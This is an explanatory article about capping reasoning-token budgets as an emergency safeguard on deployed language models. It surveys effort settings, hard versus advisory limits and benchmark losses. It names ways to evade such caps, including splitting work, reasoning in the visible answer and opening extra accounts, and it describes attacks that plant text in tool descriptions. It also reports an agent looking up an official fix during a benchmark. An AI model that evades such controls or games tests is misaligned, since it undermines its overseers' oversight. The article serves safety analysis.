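# Capping AI reasoning budgets to reduce the capability of deployed models

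## What is a reasoning budget, and why would anyone cap it?

A reasoning budget is the amount of computation that a large language model (LLM), such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, may use to work through a problem before it answers. LLMs produce text one token at a time, and a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write out intermediate working, called a chain of thought, before its answer. The tokens in the chain of thought are called reasoning tokens. The company that runs the model can limit how many of them it produces, and on many hard tasks a model that produces fewer does worse. A company could therefore deliberately weaken a model that the public already uses, without replacing it, by setting a reasoning cap, which is an upper limit on reasoning tokens that users cannot raise.

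The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, warns against taking the word "reasoning" literally. He defines a reasoning model as one that outputs a trace going through a task step by step, and leaves open whether anything like human thought lies behind it. That definition is enough for a cap, since a provider can count and limit tokens whether or not they reflect such thought.

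### How a model spends its budget

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so if it has to answer at once, it can only use the arithmetic behind the first few tokens to work on the problem. If it writes down intermediate results, later tokens can build on them, and the model can split a problem into parts, check a step or abandon an approach that fails. According to OpenAI's developer guide, models typically use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the difficulty of the problem. Customers do not see these tokens but pay for them at the same rate as visible text. OpenAI advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and the answer together, because customers can be charged for a request that reaches its limit before producing an answer.

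Much of the heavy use now comes from agents, which are models that run in a loop with tools. An agent issues a command, reads the result, and issues the next command until the task is done. One task can take hundreds of calls to the model, with fresh reasoning at each. OpenAI's recent models can also reason between tool calls, and its GPT-5.6 models by default feed the reasoning from earlier turns back into later ones, so the reasoning accumulates. Anthropic's second-highest effort setting is meant for coding and agent tasks that run longer than half an hour, with token budgets in the millions, according to the company's *Effort* documentation.

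The effect of a limit on reasoning tokens depends on whether it applies to each call or to the whole task. Suppose an agent makes 200 calls and spends 5,000 reasoning tokens on each. That is a million tokens, or $40 at the output price that Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's top model. A limit of 1,000 tokens per call reduces the total to 200,000, as long as the agent doesn't make more calls. A task limit covers all the tokens used on a task, so in principle the agent can't get around it by making more calls.

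### Training compute and inference compute

Developers use training compute before release to produce a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determines how it responds. The model uses inference compute each time somebody runs it. Raschka illustrates the difference with the menu for GPT-5.6. Choosing between Luna, Terra and Sol means choosing between different sets of weights, which came from training runs of different scale. Changing the reasoning effort keeps the same weights and changes only how many tokens the model uses. In the benchmark results he shows, a smaller model at high reasoning effort sometimes scores about as well as a larger one at low effort.

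How much can inference compute do by itself? The clearest early figures come from o1, the model with which OpenAI began selling this approach. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company tested it on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% on average. When OpenAI took the most common answer out of 64 attempts, the figure was 83%, and when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts it was 93%. The weights were the same each time. (GPT-4o, an ordinary model of the day, managed 12%, but that gap mixes better training with longer working.)

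Those gains came from running many attempts side by side. Anthropic measured the other way of spending more, a longer single chain of thought. In Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), the company describes accuracy on mathematics questions as rising logarithmically with the reasoning tokens it allowed. Written out, with T for the number of tokens, that is roughly

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₂(T)

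where a and b are constants for the given model and test. Each doubling of T then adds the same b points. Run it backwards and a provider that halves the budget takes away b points, whether it cuts from 64,000 tokens to 32,000 or from 2,000 to 1,000. Trimming a generous budget would hurt very little, on this formula, and a cap that is supposed to bite has to cut by a large factor. The formula cannot hold for ever, of course, since accuracy stops at 100%. Anthropic also noted that Claude generally stopped short of its allowance, and a limit above what the model would have spent anyway does nothing.

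Agents also gain from longer runs, though the evidence here also reflects differences in training. On OSWorld, a test in which a model operates a computer with clicks and key presses, Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet began slightly ahead of its predecessor and that the lead grew with the number of steps. Given a simple memory and the ability to press the game's buttons, the model also played the video game Pokémon Red through tens of thousands of interactions and beat three of its bosses, whereas a version from the year before had failed to leave the house where the story starts.

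### From o1 to the effort scale

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024 as a separate product, so customers chose between o1 for long reasoning and GPT-4o for quick replies. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and published its training method. R1 wrote at length even on simple questions and had no built-in way to turn the reasoning off.

On 24 February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which combined both behaviours in one model. According to the launch announcement, developers could set a limit of up to 128,000 tokens on its thinking. Google's Gemini 2.5 models had a similar control, which ranged from 128 to 32,768 tokens on the Pro version. *Thinking*, a page of Google's developer documentation, calls this a soft limit and warns that the actual count varies.

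With Gemini 3, Google later replaced the token count with named levels, which its *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes as relative guidelines rather than strict guarantees. According to AI Central's newsletter history *The Thinking Dial*, OpenAI's GPT-5 launched in mid-2025 with a router that decided whether each question needed long reasoning, and GPT-5.2 offered developers five levels that December. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, decided how much to reason by default, though developers could steer it with four levels. These controls are effort settings, which make the same model do more or less work on a request depending on the level the customer picks.

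OpenAI released its current top models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. OpenAI's full scale of reasoning settings is none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max, but each model accepts only some of them. The table lists a selection of current models; the Google entries date from September 2026.

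| Provider | Model | Levels | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
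| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | low, medium, high | medium |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | low, medium, high | high |

Customers currently set the reasoning budget. In the Claude app, for example, Anthropic puts a selector for it next to the send button. Under a reasoning cap, the provider would set the maximum.

The minimum amount of reasoning has been rising too. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol reject a request for no reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 always have it on, and Gemini 3.1 Pro offers no way to turn it off. A provider that limited every customer to the lowest level on these models would still be running a model that reasons, and it might be a strong one. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 at its lower settings often outperforms earlier Claude models at xhigh, though this is a vendor's claim without figures. If it is even roughly right, capping a new model at its lowest level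 may not reduce its abilities to those of last year's models.

### The emergency cap

Suppose a provider learns, weeks after a release, that its model helps with something dangerous far more than pre-release tests had suggested. It can switch the model off, which leaves every customer without the service, retrain it, which takes time, or leave it running and hope that its filters catch the bad requests. The proposal is instead to lower the reasoning limit for everyone, which keeps the service running with a less capable model, and to raise the limit again once the provider has a better fix. There seems to be no public record of a provider doing this as an emergency safety measure, so the evidence for and against it comes from capability tests and from changes that companies made to their products for other reasons.

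The main attraction of a cap is that a provider can apply it quickly. Every request to these models already runs at some effort level, and several Claude models accept a new level between messages in the same conversation, so most of the machinery for a quick change exists. The change is reversible because the weights stay the same. The provider doesn't have to install a new model or test one from scratch, although the same is true of switching customers to a weaker model that is already running. A cap also saves computing capacity, whereas most safeguards use some. The drawback is that legitimate users lose the same reasoning as the people the provider is worried about.

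A cap on reasoning budgets would add to the many safeguards companies already have. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI models, sorts its members' protections against severe harm into five classes. The harms it is concerned about are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and dangerous autonomous behaviour by the models.

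- Capability limitation changes the weights or the training process so that the model lacks dangerous knowledge or abilities. Developers filter the training data, for example, or try to make a finished model unlearn a subject.
- Behavioural alignment trains the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep to acceptable goals when it works alone.
- Detection and intervention uses automated methods to spot worrying use, and pairs them with responses in proportion to the danger.
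- Access control governs who can use a model, which of its capabilities they can reach, and how the model can interact with outside systems.
- Supporting ecosystem measures help other people, such as governments, to defend themselves.

A reasoning cap shares the aim of capability-limitation measures but works like access control. It makes the model less capable in use without changing its weights or training, so the model keeps everything it has learned. The most similar measures in the Forum's catalogue are request rate limits and time limits on autonomous operation, which the Forum lists among the restrictions on what a model may do in its operating environment. The Forum argues that such restrictions still limit harm when other safeguards fail, and the argument for a cap is the same.

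The Forum reports that unlearning is fragile because a small amount of further training may restore what the developer removed. A cap avoids that weakness only while the provider keeps the weights private. Anyone who can download and run a model sets their own budget, so a cap can't limit openly released models.

An emergency cap affects every user, whereas the usual interventions apply only after a detector has flagged something. According to the Forum, the common ones are blocking an answer, ending a session, sending the case to a human reviewer and, in severe cases, calling the police. The cap needs no detector, which helps in the first days after a surprise, when the provider may not yet know what a dangerous request looks like.

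### Three tests

The proposal can work only if the limit is hard to bypass, impairs dangerous uses more than routine ones, and leaves the model's own safeguards intact.

Whether the limit holds depends partly on which control the provider uses. Anthropic describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and at low effort Claude still reasons on sufficiently hard problems. A determined user can also try to get around the limit by breaking one large job into many small ones. The Forum describes people using the same trick against filters, splitting a malicious request into harmless-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts.

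A cap is selective to the extent that it reduces dangerous abilities more than useful ones. OpenAI recommends its xhigh level for security reviews, among other things, and Google recommends its high setting for scanning code for vulnerabilities. If finding software flaws takes long reasoning, as this advice suggests, a cap should hinder attackers, but it should hinder defenders just as much. OpenAI also recommends xhigh for deep research and difficult programming, so a cap should reduce those abilities too. OpenAI says fast information retrieval needs no reasoning, so a model could probably still answer dangerous questions from memory under any cap.

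The worry about safeguards goes back to o1, which OpenAI taught its safety rules and how to reason about them. OpenAI reported that o1-preview, the early version, responded safely to 93.4% of a set of harmful prompts made up of edge cases and jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model into breaking its rules), compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o. The two models differ in much more than the length of their reasoning, so this comparison can't show what happens when a provider shortens the reasoning of the same model. But if part of the improvement comes from reasoning through the rules before answering, a cap could undo some of it. Anthropic warns of a more ordinary problem with Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model, which is more likely to stop early or skip a check when it runs at low effort with long agent instructions.

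## What exactly can be limited, and which limits hold?

A limit on reasoning holds if the software that runs the model enforces it, and is only advisory if it depends on the model to comply. The provider's serving software generates the model's output one token at a time, so it can count the tokens and stop at a set number, whatever the model would have written next. A request for brevity or an effort setting only changes what the model is likely to write, so the reasoning can still be longer than the provider wanted.

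The clearest evidence on this difference comes from research on latency attacks, in which someone sends a system inputs that make it do far more work than usual, to slow it down or run up its costs. Defending against these attacks is much like imposing a reasoning cap, because in both cases a user may try to get more computation than the provider wants to give. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of controlling the computation used for reasoning by the guarantee each gives. It concludes that only hard enforcement while the model runs, such as a token cap, guarantees an upper bound. Training a model to write less, or asking it to, may reduce average computation, but those methods would still need to be tested against determined attackers.

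Hard limits work even when the model itself is damaged. One attack in the survey flips one to four bits in a model's weights so that it stops producing the signal that ends an answer, but the output still stops at the external limit. Detection is much less reliable. ReasoningBomb, which describes an attack that uses innocent-looking prompts to trigger very long reasoning, reports that more than 98% of its prompts got past each kind of detector tested.

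### Asking the model to think briefly

Anyone who writes part of the prompt can ask for short reasoning. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) tested whether such requests work by asking two open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family to keep their reasoning under 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens on GSM8K, a set of school-level math questions, and counting the tokens they used.

| Requested limit | Mean tokens used, Qwen3-8B | Mean tokens used, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
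|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 397 |
| 512 | 667 | 479 |
| 1,024 | 735 | 565 |

At the tightest setting, Qwen3-8B exceeded its limit on 82.5% of the problems. The requests had some effect, since both models wrote more when given a larger allowance. But quadrupling the allowance lengthened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by only about 70%, and each model seemed to tend towards the length the problem needed. Accuracy hardly changed, which isn't surprising on questions this easy. These results come from two models in one family on one test, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about GPT or Claude.

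Other experiments had more success in reducing average length. Gu and colleagues cite a method called Concise CoT, which cut response length by roughly 48% by telling the model to reason concisely, with little loss of accuracy outside mathematics. That saves money, but it doesn't help a provider that needs to know the most reasoning any user can get.

If a provider asked for brevity in hidden instructions, any user could still ask for more reasoning in their own message. Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking* recommends adding "Please think hard before responding." to a message to encourage more reasoning, and "Answer directly without deliberating." to discourage it. Anthropic warns that the effect can depend on the exact wording, and that the second phrase doesn't reliably work on Claude Haiku 5.5.

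### Effort settings and how models learn them

An effort setting is also mostly text in the prompt. OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss, receive a line such as "Reasoning effort: low" at the start of the conversation, and Raschka suspects that GPT-5.6 works the same way. Anthropic also inserts the effort value into the prompt. Unlike with an ordinary request, the developer has trained the model to respond to this particular text, so the same line would not have the same effect on a model without that training.

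Raschka describes two ways to do the training, and developers can combine them. One is to show the model examples in which each effort label comes with an answer of the right length. The other uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. The developer puts the effort label in the prompt and subtracts a charge for length. Thinking Machines, the company behind the open model Inkling, gives the model an effort value e between 0 and 1 and adjusts the cost of each token to match. It hasn't published the formula, but in outline the reward is

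reward = score − λ(e) · T

where T is the number of tokens and λ(e) is the charge per token, which is higher when the requested effort is lower.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose this training gives a correct answer 1 point and subtracts 0.01 for every thousand tokens at high effort, or 0.1 at low effort. Another 3,000 tokens of reasoning then subtract 0.03 or 0.3, so they are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 3 percentage points at high effort, or more than 30 at low effort. Extra reasoning rarely helps that much on an easy problem, so the low-effort model answers quickly. On a hard problem where the extra reasoning raises the chance from 20% to 80%, the model should write it at either setting. A low effort setting therefore cuts reasoning least where reasoning helps most, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it as a cap.

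Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, trained Kimi K3 with something closer to a fixed allowance. On simple problems with checkable answers, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, but any answer that went over its token budget earned −1. The company started with a generous budget and lowered it to produce versions for high and low effort. It did this separately for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, then trained a single model to reproduce all nine versions. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for the modes of its V4 model and merged them. In use, however, Kimi K3 receives the effort level as an instruction in the prompt, which doesn't stop the model at a given token.

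The providers' own descriptions fit this account. OpenAI tells developers that, at each level, its models use fewer reasoning tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones. Anthropic lets the model decide on each request whether to reason at all, and says that no level guarantees any reasoning. Its highest level puts no limit on the length of reasoning. Google calls its Gemini 3 levels relative guidelines.

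An effort level also means different things on different models. Anthropic recalibrated the levels for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the same setting doesn't produce the same amount of reasoning as on Claude Sonnet 5, and it reports that Claude Opus 4.7 keeps to its level more strictly than Opus 4.6 did. A provider would have to measure each new model to know what "low" takes away. Besides affecting reasoning, lower levels tend to make Claude call tools less often and combine several operations into one, so an agent may do less work overall.

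A provider can at least enforce the choice of level. OpenAI's servers already return an error when a customer asks for a level that the model doesn't support, and the same check could reject any level above "low". But the level only guides how much the model reasons. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic suggests that developers who must keep effort low add a sentence telling the model that the task needs multistep reasoning and careful thought. A user under a cap could do the same. Anthropic gives no figure for how much reasoning this restores.

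A reasoning budget set through software between the customer and the model can also have no effect. Docker's tool for running agents on models from several companies has one common setting for the reasoning budget. According to Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning*, some providers, including xAI and Mistral, currently ignore it.

### Ceilings on reasoning and on total output

Developers could once set a numeric budget for Claude's reasoning, but agents could exceed it. According to Anthropic, in mid-2025 Claude could go over the budget when it reasoned between tool calls, up to its whole context window (all the text it can take in at once), which was then 200,000 tokens. Google's equivalent for Gemini 2.5 was a soft limit from the start.

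Anthropic has since moved away from the numeric budget. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, it told developers to use the effort setting instead and said it would remove the budget setting in a later model. According to its current guide, developers don't set a budget for reasoning tokens. So on the newest Claude models, the public controls that apply only to reasoning are advisory.

The maximum output length is still a hard limit. It covers the reasoning and the answer together, and Anthropic says that Claude never generates past it. The developer sets the limit for each call, up to the provider's maximum, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives as 128,000 tokens for that model. A provider could lower that maximum for everyone.

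But a model reasons before it answers, and an output limit doesn't prompt it to wrap up. When Verma ran Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode with a total limit of 256 tokens, the model used all 256 on reasoning in every case and never began its answer. If a provider used this as its emergency cap, its service would fail on hard questions but still work on easy ones.

### Forcing the reasoning to end

Budget forcing avoids that problem. Muennighoff and colleagues introduced it in their 2025 paper on the model s1, and *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. When the model's reasoning reaches the token budget, the software inserts the marker that normally ends the reasoning, followed by the words "Final Answer:", and the model answers from whatever working it has. The software can also lengthen reasoning by replacing an early end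 marker with "Wait" so that the model continues. Wu and colleagues used budget forcing to run open models with budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

A cap only needs to cut reasoning short, but the model then needs some ability to answer from unfinished reasoning, which developers can train. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to Raschka, NVIDIA cut complete chains of thought off at random points and kept the original final answers, so that the model practised answering from incomplete chains. When a budget is set on the finished model, the software first prompts it to end its reasoning near the limit, then closes the reasoning itself if the model hasn't. Qwen3 can also continue from a forced stop, although its developers reported that they hadn't trained it to.

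This control requires access to the text while the model is writing it. Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic don't have that access, but the companies do. For them, forcing the reasoning to end looks like the most natural way to build a cap, because it sets a fixed maximum for each call and users still get answers.

A user could get around a cap on reasoning tokens within a single call by asking the model to work through the problem in its visible answer. The cap counts only the tokens before the end marker, which separates the reasoning from the answer so that software can hide or count it. Raschka describes such markers as cosmetic and expects that a model trained without them would reason about as well. To close this gap, the provider has to limit the length of the answer too, which also hurts people who want a long document or program.

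Other methods stop the reasoning based on the model's confidence instead of a token count. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's confidence in its current answer as it reasons, and stops when confidence is high enough or is rising so slowly that the model probably won't solve the problem. The operator chooses an acceptable error rate, and the method uses problems with known answers to find thresholds that should keep errors within it. This gives a statistical guarantee about errors but doesn't cap tokens unless the operator also sets an overall maximum. The method is also unsuited to an emergency cap because it aims to save computation while preserving the ability that the provider wants to reduce.

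### An agent with 4,000 tokens a call

Suppose a provider forces reasoning to end at 4,000 tokens per call, and an agent may make 200 calls on a task. The cap allows

4,000 × 200 = 800,000

reasoning tokens for that task. That is more than six times what GPT-6 Astra can output in a single response. If the agent makes up for its shorter reasoning with twice as many calls, the ceiling doubles to 1.6 million. Anthropic makes the same point about its output limit, which applies to each request separately and so doesn't bound what an agent spends before it finishes.

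The cap may also cut much less than these numbers suggest, because agents don't spread their reasoning evenly. According to Anthropic, the first call after a new instruction typically carries most of the reasoning, later calls that only process tool results may have none, and the amount per call tends to fall as a conversation grows. If an uncapped agent spends 30,000 tokens on an opening plan and 1,000 on each of the other 199 calls, it uses 229,000 in total. The cap shortens only the plan, to 4,000 tokens, so the total falls by 11%, to 203,000.

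A task limit of 100,000 tokens would leave the same agent's 30,000-token plan whole but stop the work after another 70 calls. The per-call limit should hurt most where the agent has to solve one hard problem in one go, because it prevents long unbroken reasoning. The task limit stops the agent from persisting, so it should hurt most on long jobs made of many easy steps. Before choosing a limit, a provider has to know which of these abilities the dangerous task depends on.

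### Limits on the whole task

The closest commercial equivalent to a task limit is advisory. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a trial feature that gives Claude a token budget for all the work it does before it hands back to a person, including reasoning, tool calls, tool results and ordinary text. Anthropic's servers insert a running countdown into the conversation so that Claude can pace itself and finish tidily, for example by summarising what it has found. The company calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap", since Claude may exceed it to finish something that would be worse to interrupt.

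The smallest budget Anthropic accepts is 20,000 tokens. If the budget is clearly too small for the task, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming, Claude may refuse, do a much smaller version or stop early. A provider might want that behaviour in an emergency but can't rely on it, and legitimate customers would find it hard to tell from an ordinary refusal.

To enforce a task limit, the provider's software would have to add up the tokens used across calls and reject further calls once the total reached the limit. It could instead limit the number of calls, which gives a firm ceiling of calls times tokens per call if each call has its own hard limit. Either way, the provider has to know which calls belong to the same task, which is difficult because many agents run on the customer's computers and send the whole conversation again with every call. When the customer's software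 shortens that conversation by summarising it, Anthropic's server has no record of how many tokens the agent has already used, and the countdown starts again unless the customer reports the remaining amount. This is a minor nuisance for a customer trying to save money, but it makes a cap easy to evade for a customer who wants to. A provider that runs the agent on its own servers has a much better chance of keeping count.

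Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker can stay within the limit on every individual step and still overload a system, unless something tracks the total across all steps. In one of their examples, from software that tracks objects in video, a guard on one stage worked as designed, but an earlier stage that it didn't cover still took up 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds of tracking time. Agents have the same weakness. In another attack Gu and colleagues list, text planted in the descriptions of an agent's tools raised the cost of its tool use by up to 658 times.

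### Parallel agents and account quotas

A provider can limit how many agents one customer runs at the same time. Each agent receives text at some maximum speed, so this limits the rate of work. Ten agents at 100 tokens a second can produce at most 3.6 million tokens an hour. But it doesn't limit the total, and a customer who can wait gets the same amount of work from fewer agents. The provider must also count agents started by other agents. Gu and colleagues list an attack called Mobius Injection, in which a message to a group of connected agents multiplied the calls between them by 51.

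Account quotas limit the total tokens a customer can use over a period. One common design works like a bucket that refills with tokens at a steady rate, and each request draws from it. The provider can enforce such a quota exactly because it already counts tokens for billing. But the customer decides how to divide the tokens among tasks. A quota of 5 million tokens a day would allow six full runs of the 800,000-token agent above, so a quota generous enough for ordinary business use may not weaken the model on any single task.

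People can get around a per-account quota by opening more accounts. Gu and colleagues report an experiment on a system in which small devices pass difficult inputs to a shared server. Quotas for each sender protected the known customers but didn't limit the total when an attacker posed as many senders at once. A single quota shared by all unknown senders fixed that, and the 99th-percentile delay for legitimate requests fell from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the server then rejected 52.1% of the legitimate requests from unknown senders, up from 2.8%. An AI provider would face a similar tradeoff if it wanted a quota to hold against people who open new accounts.

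The table sets out the controls by what each one bounds.

| Control | Who sets it | Advisory or guaranteed | What it bounds | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request in the prompt | User, developer or provider | Advisory | Nothing; may lower the average | All reasoning, since users can ask for more |
| Effort setting | Customer, from the levels the provider offers | Choice of level enforceable, token use advisory | Which level the model runs at | Long reasoning on hard problems; number of calls |
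| Ceiling on reasoning tokens (older Claude and Gemini models) | Developer | Soft on Gemini 2.5; Claude 4 models could exceed it between tool calls | Roughly, the reasoning in one response | Reasoning between tool calls; number of calls |
| Maximum output length | Developer, up to the provider's maximum | Guaranteed | Reasoning plus answer in one call | Number of calls; may leave no answer |
| Forced end to reasoning | Whoever runs the model | Guaranteed | Reasoning before the end marker in one call | Working in the visible answer; number of calls |
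| Stopping by confidence | Whoever runs the model | Statistical guarantee | Rate of errors caused by stopping | Tokens, up to a separate maximum |
| Task budget with countdown | Developer | Advisory | Nothing; encourages the model to finish in time | Overruns; new conversations |
| Enforced limit on a task's tokens or calls | Whoever runs the agent or counts its calls | Guaranteed for calls the provider can link | Total tokens, or number of calls, for one task | Work split into tasks that look separate; tokens per call, if it only counts calls |
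| Limit on parallel agents | Provider | Guaranteed per account | Rate of work | Running time; extra accounts |
| Account quota | Provider | Guaranteed per account | Tokens per day or month | How much goes to one task; extra accounts |

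## How much ability is lost as the budget shrinks?

A performance-compute curve plots a model's success rate on a set of tasks against the number of tokens it may use. On hard tasks, the curve usually starts with a floor, where the model has so few tokens that it does about as well as if it answered immediately. Success then climbs with the token allowance until it reaches a plateau, where more tokens bring almost no improvement. A cap on the plateau hinders neither ordinary users nor dangerous ones, so a provider needs to know where the climb begins and how steep it is.

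Between the floor and the plateau, the logarithmic rule that Anthropic found for mathematics questions is a common approximation. In tenfold steps instead of doublings, it is

success ≈ a + k · log₁₀(tokens)

where success is in percentage points and k is the number of points that ten times as many tokens adds, about 3.3 times the gain per doubling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits the rule to a 2024 paper by Snell and colleagues.

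As an invented example, suppose a model solves 70% of a set of tasks with 100,000 tokens, and a provider cuts the limit to 10,000. If success falls by k percentage points for each tenfold cut, it drops to 65% when k is 5 and to 50% when k is 20. Now suppose success plateaus at 40,000 tokens, so only the fourfold cut from 40,000 to 10,000 reduces it. Since log₁₀(4) is about 0.6, the loss is about 3 points when k is 5 and 12 when k is 20.

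Real slopes differ at least this much. When OpenAI let o1 make 64 attempts at each AIME problem instead of one, its score rose by about 5 points per tenfold increase in attempts. *GameASG-Bench* (2026), a test of video-game programming, shows a much steeper slope. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 7 of its 47 tasks at low effort, using 37,699 reasoning tokens on average, and 19 at high effort, using 138,232. That is about 45 points per tenfold increase in tokens. Extending the line to a tenth of the high-effort tokens gives a success rate below zero, so the curve must flatten before then. At maximum effort the model used 189,210 tokens and completed 18 tasks, so its success rate appears to have leveled off.

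*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, with token budgets from 500 to 16,000 in steps of 500. With 500 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-32B solved 28.2% of 60 AIME problems and s1-32B solved 24.8%. Each further 500 tokens helped less than the last, and beyond 12,000 they lowered accuracy, so cutting the budget from 16,000 to 12,000 would have made both models more accurate.

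Ability can also be measured by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a given success rate, such as 50%. *Think Fast* (2026) compared the time people need for a problem with the reasoning tokens models use on it, and found that a tenfold rise in tokens went with roughly a sevenfold rise in human time. If the same ratio held for one model on a shrinking budget, a tenfold cut would shorten its time horizon to about a seventh. But the paper compared different models, so this is only a guess at what a cap would do.

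The UK AI Security Institute has measured how performance on cyberattack tasks changes with the token budget, but most published tests vary the effort setting instead of a token limit. Those tests are only a rough guide to the effect of a hard cap, which can interrupt a model halfway through its reasoning. In *PetriBench* (2026), a reasoning test, more effort consistently helped, but settings with similar names often led to very different token use across model families.

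### Eight models on four benchmarks

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* They gave eight models the same tasks, prompts and agent software, and changed only the effort level. Two of the benchmarks require a single answer to each question: AIME 2026, with 30 problems attempted ten times each, and GPQA Diamond, with 198 graduate-level science questions attempted four times each. In the other two, the model works as an agent. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that the agent carries out by typing commands into a computer, and the researchers drew 44 real software problems from SWE-Bench Pro.

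Their first SWE-Bench Pro results exaggerated the benefit of higher effort because the files given to the agent still contained the project's history, including the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol's score fell from 77.3% to 59.1% at xhigh and from 61.4% to 59.1% at low effort, which eliminated the 16-point benefit of xhigh. The table uses the corrected version and shows the percentage of tasks solved at each model's lowest reasoning level and at the highest level tested.

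| Model | Levels | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | low → xhigh | 75.7 → 96.7 | 81.8 → 90.0 | 49.4 → 70.8 | 47.7 → 56.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | low → xhigh | 89.7 → 97.0 | 86.1 → 89.8 | 65.2 → 74.2 | 50.0 → 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | low → xhigh | 96.7 → 99.7 | 91.0 → 93.1 | 76.4 → 82.0 | 59.1 → 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | low → xhigh | 72.3 → 97.3 | 78.8 → 90.0 | 57.3 → 75.3 | 56.8 → 50.0 |
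| Inkling | low → max | 77.7 → 94.3 | 65.3 → 87.9 | 31.5 → 37.1 | 25.0 → 54.5 |
| Kimi K3 | low → max | 65.7 → 90.7 | 84.2 → 94.3 | 77.5 → 73.0 | 54.5 → 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | low → max | 96.3 → 95.3 | 89.8 → 89.9 (high) | 56.2 → 69.7 | 54.5 → 72.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | high → max | 86.3 → 90.7 | 89.4 → 91.9 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 54.5 → 43.2 |

For the seven models with a low setting, the median loss from the highest tested level to the lowest is about 17 points on AIME, 8 on GPQA, 9 on Terminal-Bench and 11 on SWE-Bench Pro. The losses vary a lot between models, and Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, lost more than Sol on every benchmark. Sol still solved more than three-quarters of the Terminal-Bench tasks at low effort, so it would remain a capable agent if capped at that level. The study left out the max setting for the OpenAI and Anthropic models because it cost too much.

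The agent results are imprecise because the researchers could afford only one run per task at each level. Sol's 82.0% on Terminal-Bench, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from 73% to 89%, so differences of a few points in the last two columns mean little for any one model.

The loss seems to be larger on longer tasks. To check their results, Sun and colleagues analysed published runs on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks with four runs per task at each effort level. At low effort, Luna solved only five of the tasks even once in four runs. With two attempts per task at xhigh, it would solve about 71% of the 113. With two attempts, Sol would solve about 60% at low effort and 80% at xhigh.

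### Tasks gained and lost

Sun and colleagues found that models often fail tasks at high effort that they solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, Sol solved 76 of the 89 tasks at high and 73 at xhigh, gaining five tasks and losing eight. All eight models failed at their highest level on at least one task that they had solved at their lowest. On GPQA, Inkling solved a net 16 more questions at medium than at low, but it failed all four attempts at medium on five questions it had solved at low.

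Models sometimes solve a task at a lower effort level and fail it at a higher one, but much of this is probably luck. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a task at either level and tries once at each, there is a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) that it succeeds at the lower level and fails at the higher one, even though the extra reasoning did no harm. A stricter test on the DeepSWE runs counted a task as lost only if all four attempts at the higher level failed. Every model still lost at least one task at each step up in effort. But the researchers report that these losses occurred about as often as expected by chance, and they don't claim that more effort made any particular task harder.

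A lower reasoning budget reduces a model's average success rate, but a model that fails a task in one run may still succeed in the next. A single failed test at a low budget is therefore weak evidence that the cap has put a dangerous task out of the model's reach.

### Effort as a multiplier

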